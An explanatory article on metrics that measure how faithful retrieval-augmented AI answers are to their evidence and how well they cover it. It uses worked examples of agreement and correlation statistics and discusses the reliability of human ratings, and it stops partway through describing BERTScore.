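# Measuring whether AI answers are faithful to retrieved evidence and cover it: the metrics and how well they match human judgement

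## What does it mean for an answer to be faithful to its evidence, and to cover it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, answers a question using documents retrieved by a search step. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had a retriever, which picked a few relevant passages from 21 million hundred-word pieces of Wikipedia, and a generator, a language model that wrote the answer using those passages as part of its input. They trained the two together, but many later systems skip that step and paste the passages into the prompt of an off-the-shelf model. The operator of a RAG system can update its knowledge by changing the documents, and readers can check an answer against the text it came from, though checking only helps if the answer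 keeps to that text.

An answer based on retrieved documents can contain claims that the documents do not support, or leave out important information that they contain. Faithfulness is the degree to which the evidence, meaning the text used to check the answer, supports the answer's content. It is separate from factuality, which is whether the content is true in the world, regardless of the evidence. Coverage is the share of the required information that the answer contains.

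Papers use these terms inconsistently. Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024) call faithfulness "adherence" in *RAGBench*, a collection of 100,000 labelled RAG answers, and treat "groundedness" and "attribution" as synonyms. *DCD* (2026) uses "factual" to mean faithful, since its "strict binary factual accuracy" compares the answer only with its retrieved text.

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Someone asks what a trial of a new blood-pressure drug found, and the retriever returns this passage:

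> The trial enrolled 412 adults and lasted 12 weeks. The drug lowered systolic pressure by 8 mmHg compared with placebo. Eleven patients on the drug stopped taking it because of dizziness.

(Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading.) Here are four possible answers:

- Answer A: The drug lowered systolic pressure by 8 mmHg against placebo.
- Answer B: The drug lowered systolic pressure by 18 mmHg over 12 weeks, and eleven patients stopped taking it because of dizziness.
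- Answer C: The drug lowered systolic pressure by 8 mmHg against placebo. High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke.
- Answer D: a word-for-word copy of the passage.

### Contradiction and addition

Answers B and C both depart from the evidence. B contradicts the passage, because the passage and the figure of 18 can't both be right. C adds a claim about stroke that the passage neither supports nor contradicts.

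Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew a similar distinction for automatic summarization in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They called an error intrinsic when a summary misuses material from its source, and extrinsic when it adds material the source does not contain. Later papers often use "intrinsic" only for errors that contradict the source. In an example from *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023), the source mentions an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates it to 2015 makes an intrinsic error, and one that adds a flood makes an extrinsic error.

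The two definitions do not quite match. One of the intrinsic errors that Maynez and colleagues discuss is a summary calling Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". The phrase is made from words in the article, but the article neither supports nor contradicts it. *HalluLens* (2025) then changed the definitions again by judging extrinsic errors against the model's training data. Using that scheme, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) classes all the errors in a RAG corpus as intrinsic, including additions. "Contradiction" and "addition" are therefore less ambiguous terms than "intrinsic" and "extrinsic".

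Additions are much more common than contradictions. Maynez and colleagues had three raters mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Between 63% and 72% of each system's summaries contained an extrinsic error (an addition), while 17% to 20% contained an intrinsic one. The models are long obsolete and the test was odd, since 77% of the journalists' own summaries also failed it because they had been written as introductions. But the same imbalance appears in RAG. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected 17,790 responses from six 2023 models and had annotators mark every unsupported stretch of words. Additions far outnumbered contradictions, especially in question answering.

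That imbalance can make a metric look better than it is. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) reports a detector that, on the same corpus, caught 76% of the evident additions and 83% of the subtle ones, but only 16% of the evident contradictions and 18% of the subtle ones. The paper conjectures that additions stand out because they resemble nothing in the input. A contradiction that replaces an 8 with an 18 closely resembles the input. In the question-answering part of that test, contradictions made up about 7.5% of the unsupported text, so a detector could miss nearly all of them and still have a respectable average score.

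### True but unfaithful, false but faithful

The stroke sentence in Answer C is true but unfaithful, because the model took it from its training and not from the passage. Models do this often enough to affect accuracy figures. On questions where no retrieved document contained the right answer, the original system of Lewis and colleagues still got 11.8% right. A strict judge of faithfulness would give those correct answers no credit.

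An answer can also be faithful but false. Suppose the trial report has a misprint and the real reduction was 6 mmHg. Answer A is then false but still fully faithful to the report. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, makes the same point about answers that follow an incorrect document. Comparing the answer with the passage, however carefully, will not reveal the misprint.

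Researchers disagree about whether an answer may add something that is true but not supported by its evidence. Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions are acceptable in a summary when the background knowledge improves it, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that true additions could improve a summary. In the data of Maynez and colleagues, this allowance would have made little difference, since over 90% of the extrinsic errors were also false. For RAG, Niu and colleagues counted unsupported statements as errors even when they might be true, because models are often wrong about details and RAG systems are usually instructed not to go beyond the documents. They tagged such statements separately, so that users of the corpus who disagree can accept them.

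The choice depends on what the answer is for. A patient might welcome the remark about stroke, but an editor who has to trace every sentence to a source would cut it. Strictness has one practical advantage, since judging faithfulness requires only the answer and the evidence, while judging factuality requires some outside authority on what is true.

### What the answer is compared with, and in what pieces

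A metric can compare an answer with its evidence, with a reference answer that a person wrote or approved, or with a list of nuggets, each a single piece of information that a good answer should contain.

The first comparison needs no human-written text. In *Ragas*, an evaluation toolkit by Es, James and colleagues (2023), a language model splits the answer into short statements and decides whether each follows from the retrieved text. The faithfulness score is *F* = |*V*| / |*S*|, where *S* is the set of statements and *V* is the subset the model judges to be supported.

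When claims are also checked against a reference answer, the verdicts depend on how complete that answer is. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) checks each claim (a single statement that someone can verify on its own) against both the retrieved text and a reference answer. Suppose the reference for the drug trial mentions only the 8 mmHg and the dizziness. The stroke claim in Answer C then appears in neither text, so it is labelled "hallucination". If the reference had mentioned stroke, the same sentence would count as correct "self-knowledge". The "12 weeks" in Answer B is true and the passage supports it, but because the reference omits it, it counts as an incorrect claim that the model picked up from noise in the documents.

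Metrics also differ in how much text they judge at once. Friel and colleagues judge the whole answer, which passes only if the evidence supports all of it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which assessors give each sentence 1 if the cited passage fully supports it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Ragas checks each claim and calculates the fraction that are supported. Answer B is a single sentence with one wrong claim out of three, so it scores 0 by Friel and colleagues' method, 0.5 by the TREC method (if it cites the trial passage) and 0.67 by Ragas.

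The gap between claim-level and whole-answer scores widens as answers get longer. If each claim had a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with twenty claims would be fully supported only 36% of the time. A system that scores 0.36 on whole answers may therefore be as faithful as one that scores 0.95 on individual claims.

For the four answers, with the passage broken into four nuggets (412 adults, 12 weeks, the 8 mmHg reduction, the eleven who stopped), the scores come out like this:

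| Answer | Claims with support | Faithfulness | Whole-answer verdict | Nuggets present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | pass | 1 of 4 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | fail | 2 of 4 |
| C | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | fail | 1 of 4 |
| D | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | pass | 4 of 4 |

B scores higher than C on faithfulness, although B reports more than twice a drug's actual effect and C only adds a harmless true statement. The score is a proportion of claims, so it does not show which claim was wrong or how much the error matters. D gets full marks on every measure by copying. Maynez and colleagues anticipated this problem when they pointed out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a system can game any measure that checks only for support.

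Answer A is the more worrying case because it looks like a good answer, with perfect faithfulness, but leaves out the side effect. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, tested how far this kind of omission distorts comparisons between models. Six models had to explain decisions in Formula 1 races, such as when to change tyres, from timing data. A program can list every fact that a full explanation of these decisions should mention. Precision was the share of a model's claims that the data supported. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, and covered 0.46 of the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision, 0.82, and covered 0.84.

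Claude Sonnet 4.6 rises from last to first, by a wide margin, once Santillana's score combines precision and coverage, which suggests that a ranking on faithfulness alone can mislead. Santillana emphasizes grok-4.3's drop from first to last, but this is weaker evidence. Grok-4.3 led on precision by only a thousandth, trailed fifth place on the combined score by less than a hundredth, and came first in English.

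### Three things called coverage

"Coverage" and "recall" each refer to at least three quantities in this literature. Suppose the document collection also holds a follow-up report that the patients' blood pressure returned to its old level a month after treatment ended, but the retriever missed it. Five pieces of information now matter.

1. Did retrieval find the needed text? It found four pieces of the five, or 0.8, whatever the model then wrote.
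2. Did the answer use what retrieval found? Answer D used four of four, Answer A one of four.
3. Does the answer contain everything relevant in the collection? Answer D has four of five, Answer A one of five.

The third figure is the product of the other two. For Answer A, 4/5 × 1/4 = 1/5. The equality is exact if the model supplies none of the needed facts from memory; any it does supply add to the product. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) splits the recall of cited sources into a retriever part and a generator part in the same way, to locate where the loss occurs. This helps identify which step to improve. Answer D's only gap comes from the search step, so a better language model would not close it.

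Ru and colleagues call the first two quantities "claim recall" and "context utilization", and their plain "recall" is the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the response. The "context recall" of *ragR* (2026) and the "retrieval coverage score" of *DCD* both assess the retrieved text rather than the answer. The "completeness" of Friel and colleagues is the second quantity measured by length of text, the share of the relevant retrieved text that the answer used. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) clearly separates the two by using "evidence recall" for retrieval and "evidence coverage" for the answer. Coverage scores can have different denominators, which readers should check before comparing them.

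The third quantity is the hardest to measure because it requires a list of everything relevant. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, build such a list from a pool of documents that human assessors or a language model have judged relevant, whether or not the system under test retrieved them. Nobody judges all 113 million passages in their collection, so a fact that appears only in an unjudged document never reaches the list. Outside closed settings like Santillana's race data, such a list can include only the relevant facts that somebody has found.

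### The families of metrics

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, by Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, describes many of the automatic measures in use. They define faithfulness to include agreement with a correct answer as well as with a source, so their review includes measures of quite different things. The table sorts the main families of measures by what each one compares.

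| Family | What it compares | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE, BLEU) | The words of the answer and of a reference answer | A degree of overlap |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | Numerical representations of the words in the answer and in a reference answer, sometimes the evidence | A similarity score |
| Question answering | The replies that a model draws from the answer and from the evidence to the same questions | The share of replies that match |
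| Entailment models | The evidence and an answer, sentence or claim | Probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neither |
| Trained classifiers (checkers) | A document and a claim or answer | Supported or unsupported, sometimes word by word |
| Language-model judges | Whatever the prompt includes, usually the evidence and a list of claims | A label for each claim, or a rating of the whole answer |
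| Nugget-based coverage | The answer and a list of nuggets | The share of nuggets present |
| Citation checks | Each sentence and the passages it cites | The share of citations that support their sentence, and the share of sentences with support |

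## How is a metric tested against human ratings, and how reliable are the ratings?

Researchers test a metric by running it on answers that people have already rated and calculating how closely its scores agree with the ratings. Papers often report the result as one number, such as a correlation of 0.8 with human judgement. That number can mean very different things, depending on the statistic and on what the researchers averaged before computing it. Researchers also treat the human ratings as correct in this comparison, and they often aren't.

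### Collecting the ratings

The simplest human label is a yes or no on whether the evidence supports the claim. The TREC assessors could also choose a third level, partial support. In other studies, raters give a score from 1 to 5, or any number between 0 and 1.

The type of label limits the choice of statistic, because only ordered labels can be closer together or further apart. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that a statistic for ordered ratings should treat ratings of 1 and 2 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 4.

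The raters may be experts or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online and usually cost less. Datasets also differ in how many people rate each item. SummEval, a widely used collection of 1,600 summaries, has scores from three experts for each summary. SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing entailment, has five labels for each pair. With several raters, researchers can take the majority label or the mean, and can also measure how much the raters differ. Many faithfulness benchmarks publish only one label per answer, which hides any disagreement.

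### Agreement on yes-or-no labels

Suppose raters have labelled 100 claims, 90 as supported and 10 as unsupported. One checker accepts all 100. Another accepts 81 of the 90 supported claims and rejects 8 of the 10 unsupported ones.

| Statistic | Accepts everything | Makes distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that match) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| True-positive rate (share of supported claims accepted) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
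| True-negative rate (share of unsupported claims rejected) | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of the two rates) | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Because most claims are supported, a checker that labels every claim "supported" gets high accuracy without detecting any errors. Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight by averaging the checker's accuracy on each. Papers on error detectors often treat "unsupported" as the positive class, which swaps sensitivity and specificity but leaves balanced accuracy unchanged.

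Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), corrects for agreement by chance. Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each side assigned its labels at random in the same proportions as before. The second checker accepts 83 claims in all, so *p*ₑ = 0.90 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.764, and κ = (0.89 − 0.764) / 0.236 = 0.53.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters and to ordered scales. Its formula is α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

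Many checkers return a probability of support, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a claim passes. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. A checker with a high AUC can still give bad verdicts. If it gave every supported claim 0.99 and every unsupported claim 0.95, its AUC would be perfect, but it would accept every claim at a threshold of 0.5.

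### Correlation between scores

For graded scores, researchers mostly use one of three correlation coefficients, each running from −1 to 1. Pearson's *r* measures how close the metric's scores and the human ratings come to a straight-line relationship. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's *r* calculated on ranks. Kendall's τ is based on whether the metric and the raters put each pair of items in the same order. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

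Suppose that raters order five systems V, W, X, Y, Z and a metric orders them V, W, Y, X, Z. The metric agrees with the raters on nine of the ten pairs, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Spearman's ρ for the same orders is 0.9. If the raters' average scores are 90, 80, 71, 70 and 50, and the metric's are 90, 80, 70, 71 and 50, Pearson's *r* is 0.999. All three figures result from the same small disagreement, so it makes little sense to compare a Kendall figure from one paper with a Pearson figure from another.

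A tau of 0.8 on five systems is also weaker evidence than it looks. Five of the 120 possible orders have a tau of at least 0.8, so a metric that ranked the systems at random would do as well about 4% of the time.

Ties complicate matters. If raters score 100 answers from 1 to 5, at least 20 answers must share a score. The common "b" version of Kendall's tau adjusts for ties:

τ = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *T*)(*P* + *Q* + *U*))

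Here *P* is the number of pairs that the metric and the ratings rank in the same order, *Q* is the number they rank in opposite orders, *T* is the number tied only in the metric, and *U* is the number tied only in the ratings. Elangovan and colleagues note that researchers still dispute how well rank correlations handle many ties.

### Good on systems, poor on single answers

A metric can rank systems well and still be nearly useless for scoring a single answer, because averaging over many answers cancels random errors. Suppose systems' true average quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 across systems. On any one answer, the metric's score and the rater's score each differ from that system's true average by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If researchers pool all the single answers, the expected Pearson correlation between the two scores is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²)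 = 0.10. If they first average 100 answers from each system, the standard deviation of the errors falls to 0.03, and the expected correlation rises to 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.03²) = 0.92.

Published correlations with human ratings are also higher for whole systems than for single outputs. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU, the word-overlap measure, correlated above 0.9 with human ratings of whole systems translating into English, but below 0.5 on single segments. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022), which covers rewriting sentences to be more or less formal, reports correlations between 0.93 and 0.97 over eight systems and between 0.33 and 0.42 over 640 sentences. Part of the gap in the 2022 paper arises because it uses Pearson correlation for systems and a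 version of Kendall correlation for sentences.

Averaging removes only independent errors. If a metric marks down a writing style that one system always uses, the error affects all of that system's scores and stays in their average.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, distinguish four ways to group the scores:

- System level: average each system's scores, then correlate the averages.
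- Global level: pool all answers from all systems and correlate them at once.
- Input level: correlate the different systems' answers to one question, then average over questions.
- Item level: correlate one system's answers to different questions, then average over systems.

The item-level correlation is the relevant one for an operator who runs a single RAG system and wants to find its bad answers. The global correlation can overstate how well the metric finds them, because some of that correlation comes from distinguishing good systems from bad ones. In the example with errors of 0.3, all of the global correlation comes from differences between systems, and the item-level correlation would be zero.

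Gao and colleagues combined the four groupings with the three coefficients and applied all twelve measures to 32 metrics. On SummEval, no two measures ranked the metrics the same way, and changing the grouping affected the rankings most. When Gao and colleagues split the data in half and ranked the metrics on each half, system-level correlation gave the least stable results. Their datasets covered 5 to 16 systems, so each system-level correlation was computed from at most 16 points.

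*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) shows how uncertain a published correlation can be. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, the 95% confidence interval for Kendall's tau on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could have ranked systems much as people did or no better than chance. Scoring the systems with the metric on all 11,490 test documents, rather than only the 100 with human ratings, narrowed such intervals by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on a second dataset.

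The human ratings also limited the precision. Deutsch and colleagues drew two random sets of 100 documents and ranked the systems by their human scores on each. The tau between the two rankings reached only about 0.8 to 0.85.

Deutsch and colleagues also found that easy comparisons inflate system-level agreement. Test collections often include systems from several years, so many pairs differ greatly in quality and almost any metric orders them correctly. But researchers mostly need to compare systems of similar quality. In the papers Deutsch and colleagues surveyed, the average reported improvement was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points, and for systems closer than that, the metric's ordering barely correlated with the raters'. The metrics are old, but the problem affects any metric validated on a mixture of strong and weak systems.

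### Human correlation is one condition of five

*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) proposed five requirements for a metric of "factuality", which here means faithfulness to the source document.

1. Boundedness: there are known scores for a very bad and a very good text, so that readers can place the scores in between.
2. Sensitivity: the score falls as the number of errors rises.
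3. Robustness: this holds for different types of error.
4. Generality: the other four conditions hold in different domains.
5. Human correlation: the score agrees with people's judgements of faithfulness.

On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, BERTScore averaged 83.76 for the original summaries and 80.08 for random summaries of other articles. An unrelated summary can therefore score about 80 out of 100, which a reader might mistake for a respectable result.

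To test how sensitive metrics are to errors, Gabriel and colleagues put one, two or three errors into human-written summaries of news articles and dialogues. Some metrics' scores rose with more errors when they should have fallen. On the BBC summaries, ROUGE-L rose from 9.42 with one error to 9.55 with three when the errors did not involve names or other entities. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, so replacing "decreased" with "increased" barely changes the score.

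Planted errors make it possible to test a metric without human ratings, but a metric that detects them may still miss real errors. FEQA is a metric that generates questions from a summary and tries to answer them from the source. Its scores fell steadily as planted errors increased. On 250 model-written summaries, however, their correlation with the errors that people found was 0.04, when a working metric should have a clearly negative correlation. None of the ten metrics did well on this test. The strongest correlation for the BBC summaries was BERTScore's −0.17, and BERTScore's correlation on dialogues was 0.03.

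The sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation because Gabriel and colleagues calculated each correlation from only three averages, one for each number of planted errors. Many of the correlations are −0.99 or −1.00, but with three points even −0.99 has a *p*-value of about 0.09.

### Disagreement between raters as a ceiling

If raters disagree with one another, no metric can agree with all of them. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, cites a typical inter-rater agreement (alpha) of 0.4 to 0.7 for human ratings of summary faithfulness and factual correctness. It argues that much of the disagreement between LLM judges comes from the task, since people disagree about as much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites a 2019 survey that found an agreement (kappa) of 0.3 to 0.6 on subjective rating tasks.

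That argument does not apply to every dataset. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their ratings had an average pairwise Pearson correlation of 0.967. Noise in the ratings could hardly explain a large gap between their ratings and those of the two LLM judges under test. Researchers therefore have to measure the ceiling set by rating noise on their own data.

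The highest correlation a metric can reach with human ratings is above the correlation between two raters. If two raters correlate at *r* and their errors are independent, a perfect metric would correlate with either of them at √*r*, which is 0.71 when *r* = 0.5. It would correlate at 0.87 with the average of three such raters, because their errors partly cancel. So a metric that agrees with people better than they agree with one another has not necessarily outperformed them, and may still be well below the maximum.

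Elangovan and colleagues show how disagreement among human raters can hide a metric's faults. They had Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, label sentence pairs from MNLI, another entailment collection with five human labels per pair. Over the whole dataset, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the human majority label and the model's majority label over repeated runs, so the model seemed to match the people.

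The picture changed when they split the data by how far the people agreed:

| Pairs | Share of data | Alpha among people | Alpha, human majority and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model appeared to outperform the human raters only on pairs where the raters disagreed. Even random labels can look good on such pairs. When two raters disagree about an item, a random third label matches one of them or neither, so its agreement with them can't be lower than their agreement with each other.

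The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The figure of 1.00 comes from selecting the unanimous pairs, and a sixth person would probably not have matched all of them. The table also compares single human labels with a majority label, which is less noisy. But the main finding still holds, because the model's label differed from the people's on 11% of the pairs where all five agreed, and on 20% of such pairs in SNLI. The overall figure of 0.72 does not show these mistakes.

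Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for clear and disputed items. They also question using Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between people and machines. Krippendorff designed it for interchangeable raters whose errors are random, but a model may make the same mistake every time.

### When nearly every answer is faithful

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) studied a working RAG system that answers questions from the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators rated 100 of its answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, relevance to the question and quality of the retrieved documents. Faithfulness averaged 4.78. Agreement between the annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.50 for relevance and 0.60 for retrieval quality, but only 0.01 for faithfulness. Even so, their average faithfulness ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with those of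 an LLM judge, Qwen3-32B.

Hussain and Nielbo attribute the alpha of 0.01 to a ceiling effect. When almost every answer gets the top score, the disagreement expected by chance is so small that a few disagreements are enough to bring alpha down to zero. For example, if two raters each give 95 answers a 5 and five answers a 4, but choose different answers for the 4s, they agree on 90% of the answers. The observed disagreement is then 0.10 and the disagreement expected by chance is 0.095, so alpha is −0.05.

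They go too far, however, in claiming that even perfectly consistent annotators would have an alpha near zero under these conditions. If both annotators had given their 4s to the same five answers, they would have agreed on every answer, and alpha would be 1. An alpha of 0.01 therefore suggests that the annotators hardly agreed on which answers fell short.

This makes the correlation of 0.59 hard to explain, since an average of three mostly random ratings should not correlate so strongly with anything. The annotators may have differed in strictness, which lowers alpha but has less effect on how the average ratings rank the answers. Either way, the sample has so few bad answers that it provides little evidence of how well the judge would detect them.

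The same shortage affects true-negative rates. The checker in the earlier example rejected 8 of 10 unsupported claims. The test used 100 claims in all, but because only ten were unsupported, a 95% confidence interval for the checker's true-negative rate runs from about 49% to 94%. To measure how many errors a metric catches, researchers need to collect enough errors, for instance by including weaker systems.

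### What fifty rated answers can validate

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) used Ragas, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, to measure the faithfulness of 122 configurations of a RAG system. To check the scores, two experts independently rated 50 answers from 0 to 1.

| Statistic | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Expert 1 and Ragas | Expert 2 and Ragas |
|---|---|---|---|
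| Pearson's *r* | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Scores within 0.1 of each other | 80% | 54% | not reported |

Ragas would look much better in a paper that reported only the first row than in one that reported only the second. It separates clearly faithful answers from clearly unfaithful ones, but it often orders similar answers differently from the experts. The experts' own tau of 0.67 shows that some of those distinctions are hard for people too.

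Levy and colleagues accept these 50 answers as evidence that Ragas scores single answers reasonably well, but not that it ranks the 122 configurations correctly. One reason they give is that a correlation from 50 examples has a standard error of about 0.14. However, that figure applies to correlations near zero, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 0.72 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.83. Their other reason is decisive, because 50 answers spread over 122 configurations is less than one answer per configuration, which is too few to calculate a human ranking to compare with the one from Ragas.

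In a separate check, two language models compared answers from 12 of the configurations in pairs. They judged 79% of the comparisons to be ties, and the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.36 with the Ragas ranking. With only 12 configurations, a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance, and Levy and colleagues had deliberately chosen pairs with similar Ragas scores. The result doesn't support ranking configurations by small differences in Ragas scores, but it doesn't prove that the Ragas ranking is wrong.

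To validate a metric's ranking of systems, researchers need human ratings of enough answers from each one. Hussain and Nielbo report that their judge ranked five retrieval methods consistently with human raters, but the comparison used only 100 answers, an average of 20 per method.

### Whole-answer labels that miss local errors

Most faithfulness benchmarks assume that raters approve a summary only if they find every sentence in it supported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that raters often approve summaries that are only mostly right. They had five open language models label each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then combined each summary's labels by taking either the minimum, so that one unsupported sentence fails the summary, or the mean. If raters require every sentence to be supported, their ratings should correlate better with the minimum than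 with the mean.

The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. On HaluEval, a benchmark of 20,000 summaries, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, had correlations of 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, the models' error rates are too low to explain the mean's advantage over the minimum. Errors could favor the mean because a single one can flip the minimum but changes the mean only slightly. To measure the error rates, Zhang and colleagues had an annotator label 492 sentences by hand, and the highest rate was 29%.

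More direct evidence came from summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. An annotator reread samples of these and judged 61 of the 78 flagged sentences to be unsupported. Summaries flagged this way made up between 2% and 40% of those labelled "faithful", depending on the benchmark. Wrong labels also have causes other than raters' habits, such as the stray text from news websites in the reference summaries behind HaluEval.

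Lenient human ratings affect comparisons between metrics. If raters accept answers in which one sentence in ten is unfaithful to the evidence, a metric that also scores those answers as faithful will match the ratings more closely than a stricter and better metric.

### An audit of benchmark labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong and ambiguous labels in 14 fact-verification benchmarks, including the RAGTruth corpus of Niu and colleagues. Each example has a document, a statement, and a label for whether the document supports the statement. Checking one example took an annotator about four minutes, so the researchers used language models to find the labels most worth checking.

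Seo and colleagues began with 1,749 examples, after removing statements that a language model classified as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Four language models then produced verdicts on the examples, and in 40% of cases at least one verdict differed from the human label. Three LLM judges assessed the reasoning behind the differing verdicts, and the researchers kept only the 344 examples where all three approved of it. Two annotators from a pool of five co-authors then reviewed each of these examples.

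They found that 117 of the 344 labels were wrong and 159 examples were ambiguous. In the remaining 68, the label was right and the model was wrong. Mislabelled and ambiguous examples together made up 16% of the original 1,749.

The annotators also had trouble, agreeing on only 52.4% of the examples in their first round. They re-examined 171 cases before settling the final categories. The ambiguities were often small. In one example, the document uses "United" and the statement uses "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. A reader who knows football would accept the statement, but one who doesn't might reject it. Other cases depended on whether 1,000 is an acceptable rounding of 1000.3.

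Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the models. Seo and colleagues measured performance by macro F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each label and averages the two scores. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter checker trained for this task, dropped from second place to fifth among nine models. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but that of o1, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4.

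The procedure may have favoured general language models. It could find a wrong label only if a general model had given a different one, so corrections tended to move labels towards those models' answers. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to find wrong labels out of the comparison, but similar models probably give many of the same answers. o1 scored only 9.4 on the ambiguous examples partly because an example entered that set only if a language model's answer had differed from its label.

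Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% figure to the original benchmarks. Their first filter had removed about 42% of the examples, they balanced the labels by sampling, and they did not inspect the examples on which all four models agreed with the human label.

The problems also varied widely between samples. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a benchmark of news summaries, the number of statements labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, and the number labelled supported rose from 47 to 62. In the sample from RAGTruth, seven of the 100 examples were ambiguous, and the number of supported statements stayed at 50. A checker that looks too lenient on AggreFact-CNN may be accepting statements that raters had wrongly rejected.

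## Do word overlap and embedding similarity show that an answer is supported?

Word overlap and embedding similarity measure how alike two texts are, and an answer can closely resemble its evidence while contradicting it. Both are widely used and are among the automatic measures that need the least computation. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 papers presented at two conferences in 2023 and counted 92 uses of ROUGE, which measures word overlap, and 40 of BERTScore, which compares embeddings. For 77% of all metric uses, the papers gave no reason for choosing the metric.

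### Counting shared words

ROUGE usually compares an answer with a reference answer. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the count divided by the number of words (or pairs, for ROUGE-2) in the answer, and recall is the count divided by the number in the reference. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

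Suppose the reference answer for the drug trial is "The drug lowered systolic pressure by 8 mmHg against placebo", and two systems answer as follows:

- Wrong number: The drug lowered systolic pressure by 18 mmHg against placebo.
- Paraphrase: Versus placebo, the medicine cut systolic readings by 8 mmHg.

All three sentences have ten words, so each answer's precision, recall and F1 are equal. The wrong answer shares nine words with the reference and has a ROUGE-1 of 0.90, while the correct paraphrase shares six and has 0.60. The gap is wider on ROUGE-2, where the wrong answer has 0.78 and the paraphrase has 0.22.

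### How BERTScore works

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaced exact matches with degrees of similarity, so "medicine" gets credit for resembling "drug". The calculation has four steps.

1. A language model such as BERT splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors are contextual embeddings, meaning that they also depend on the surrounding words. "Cut" therefore has different vectors in "cut the pressure" and "a paper cut".
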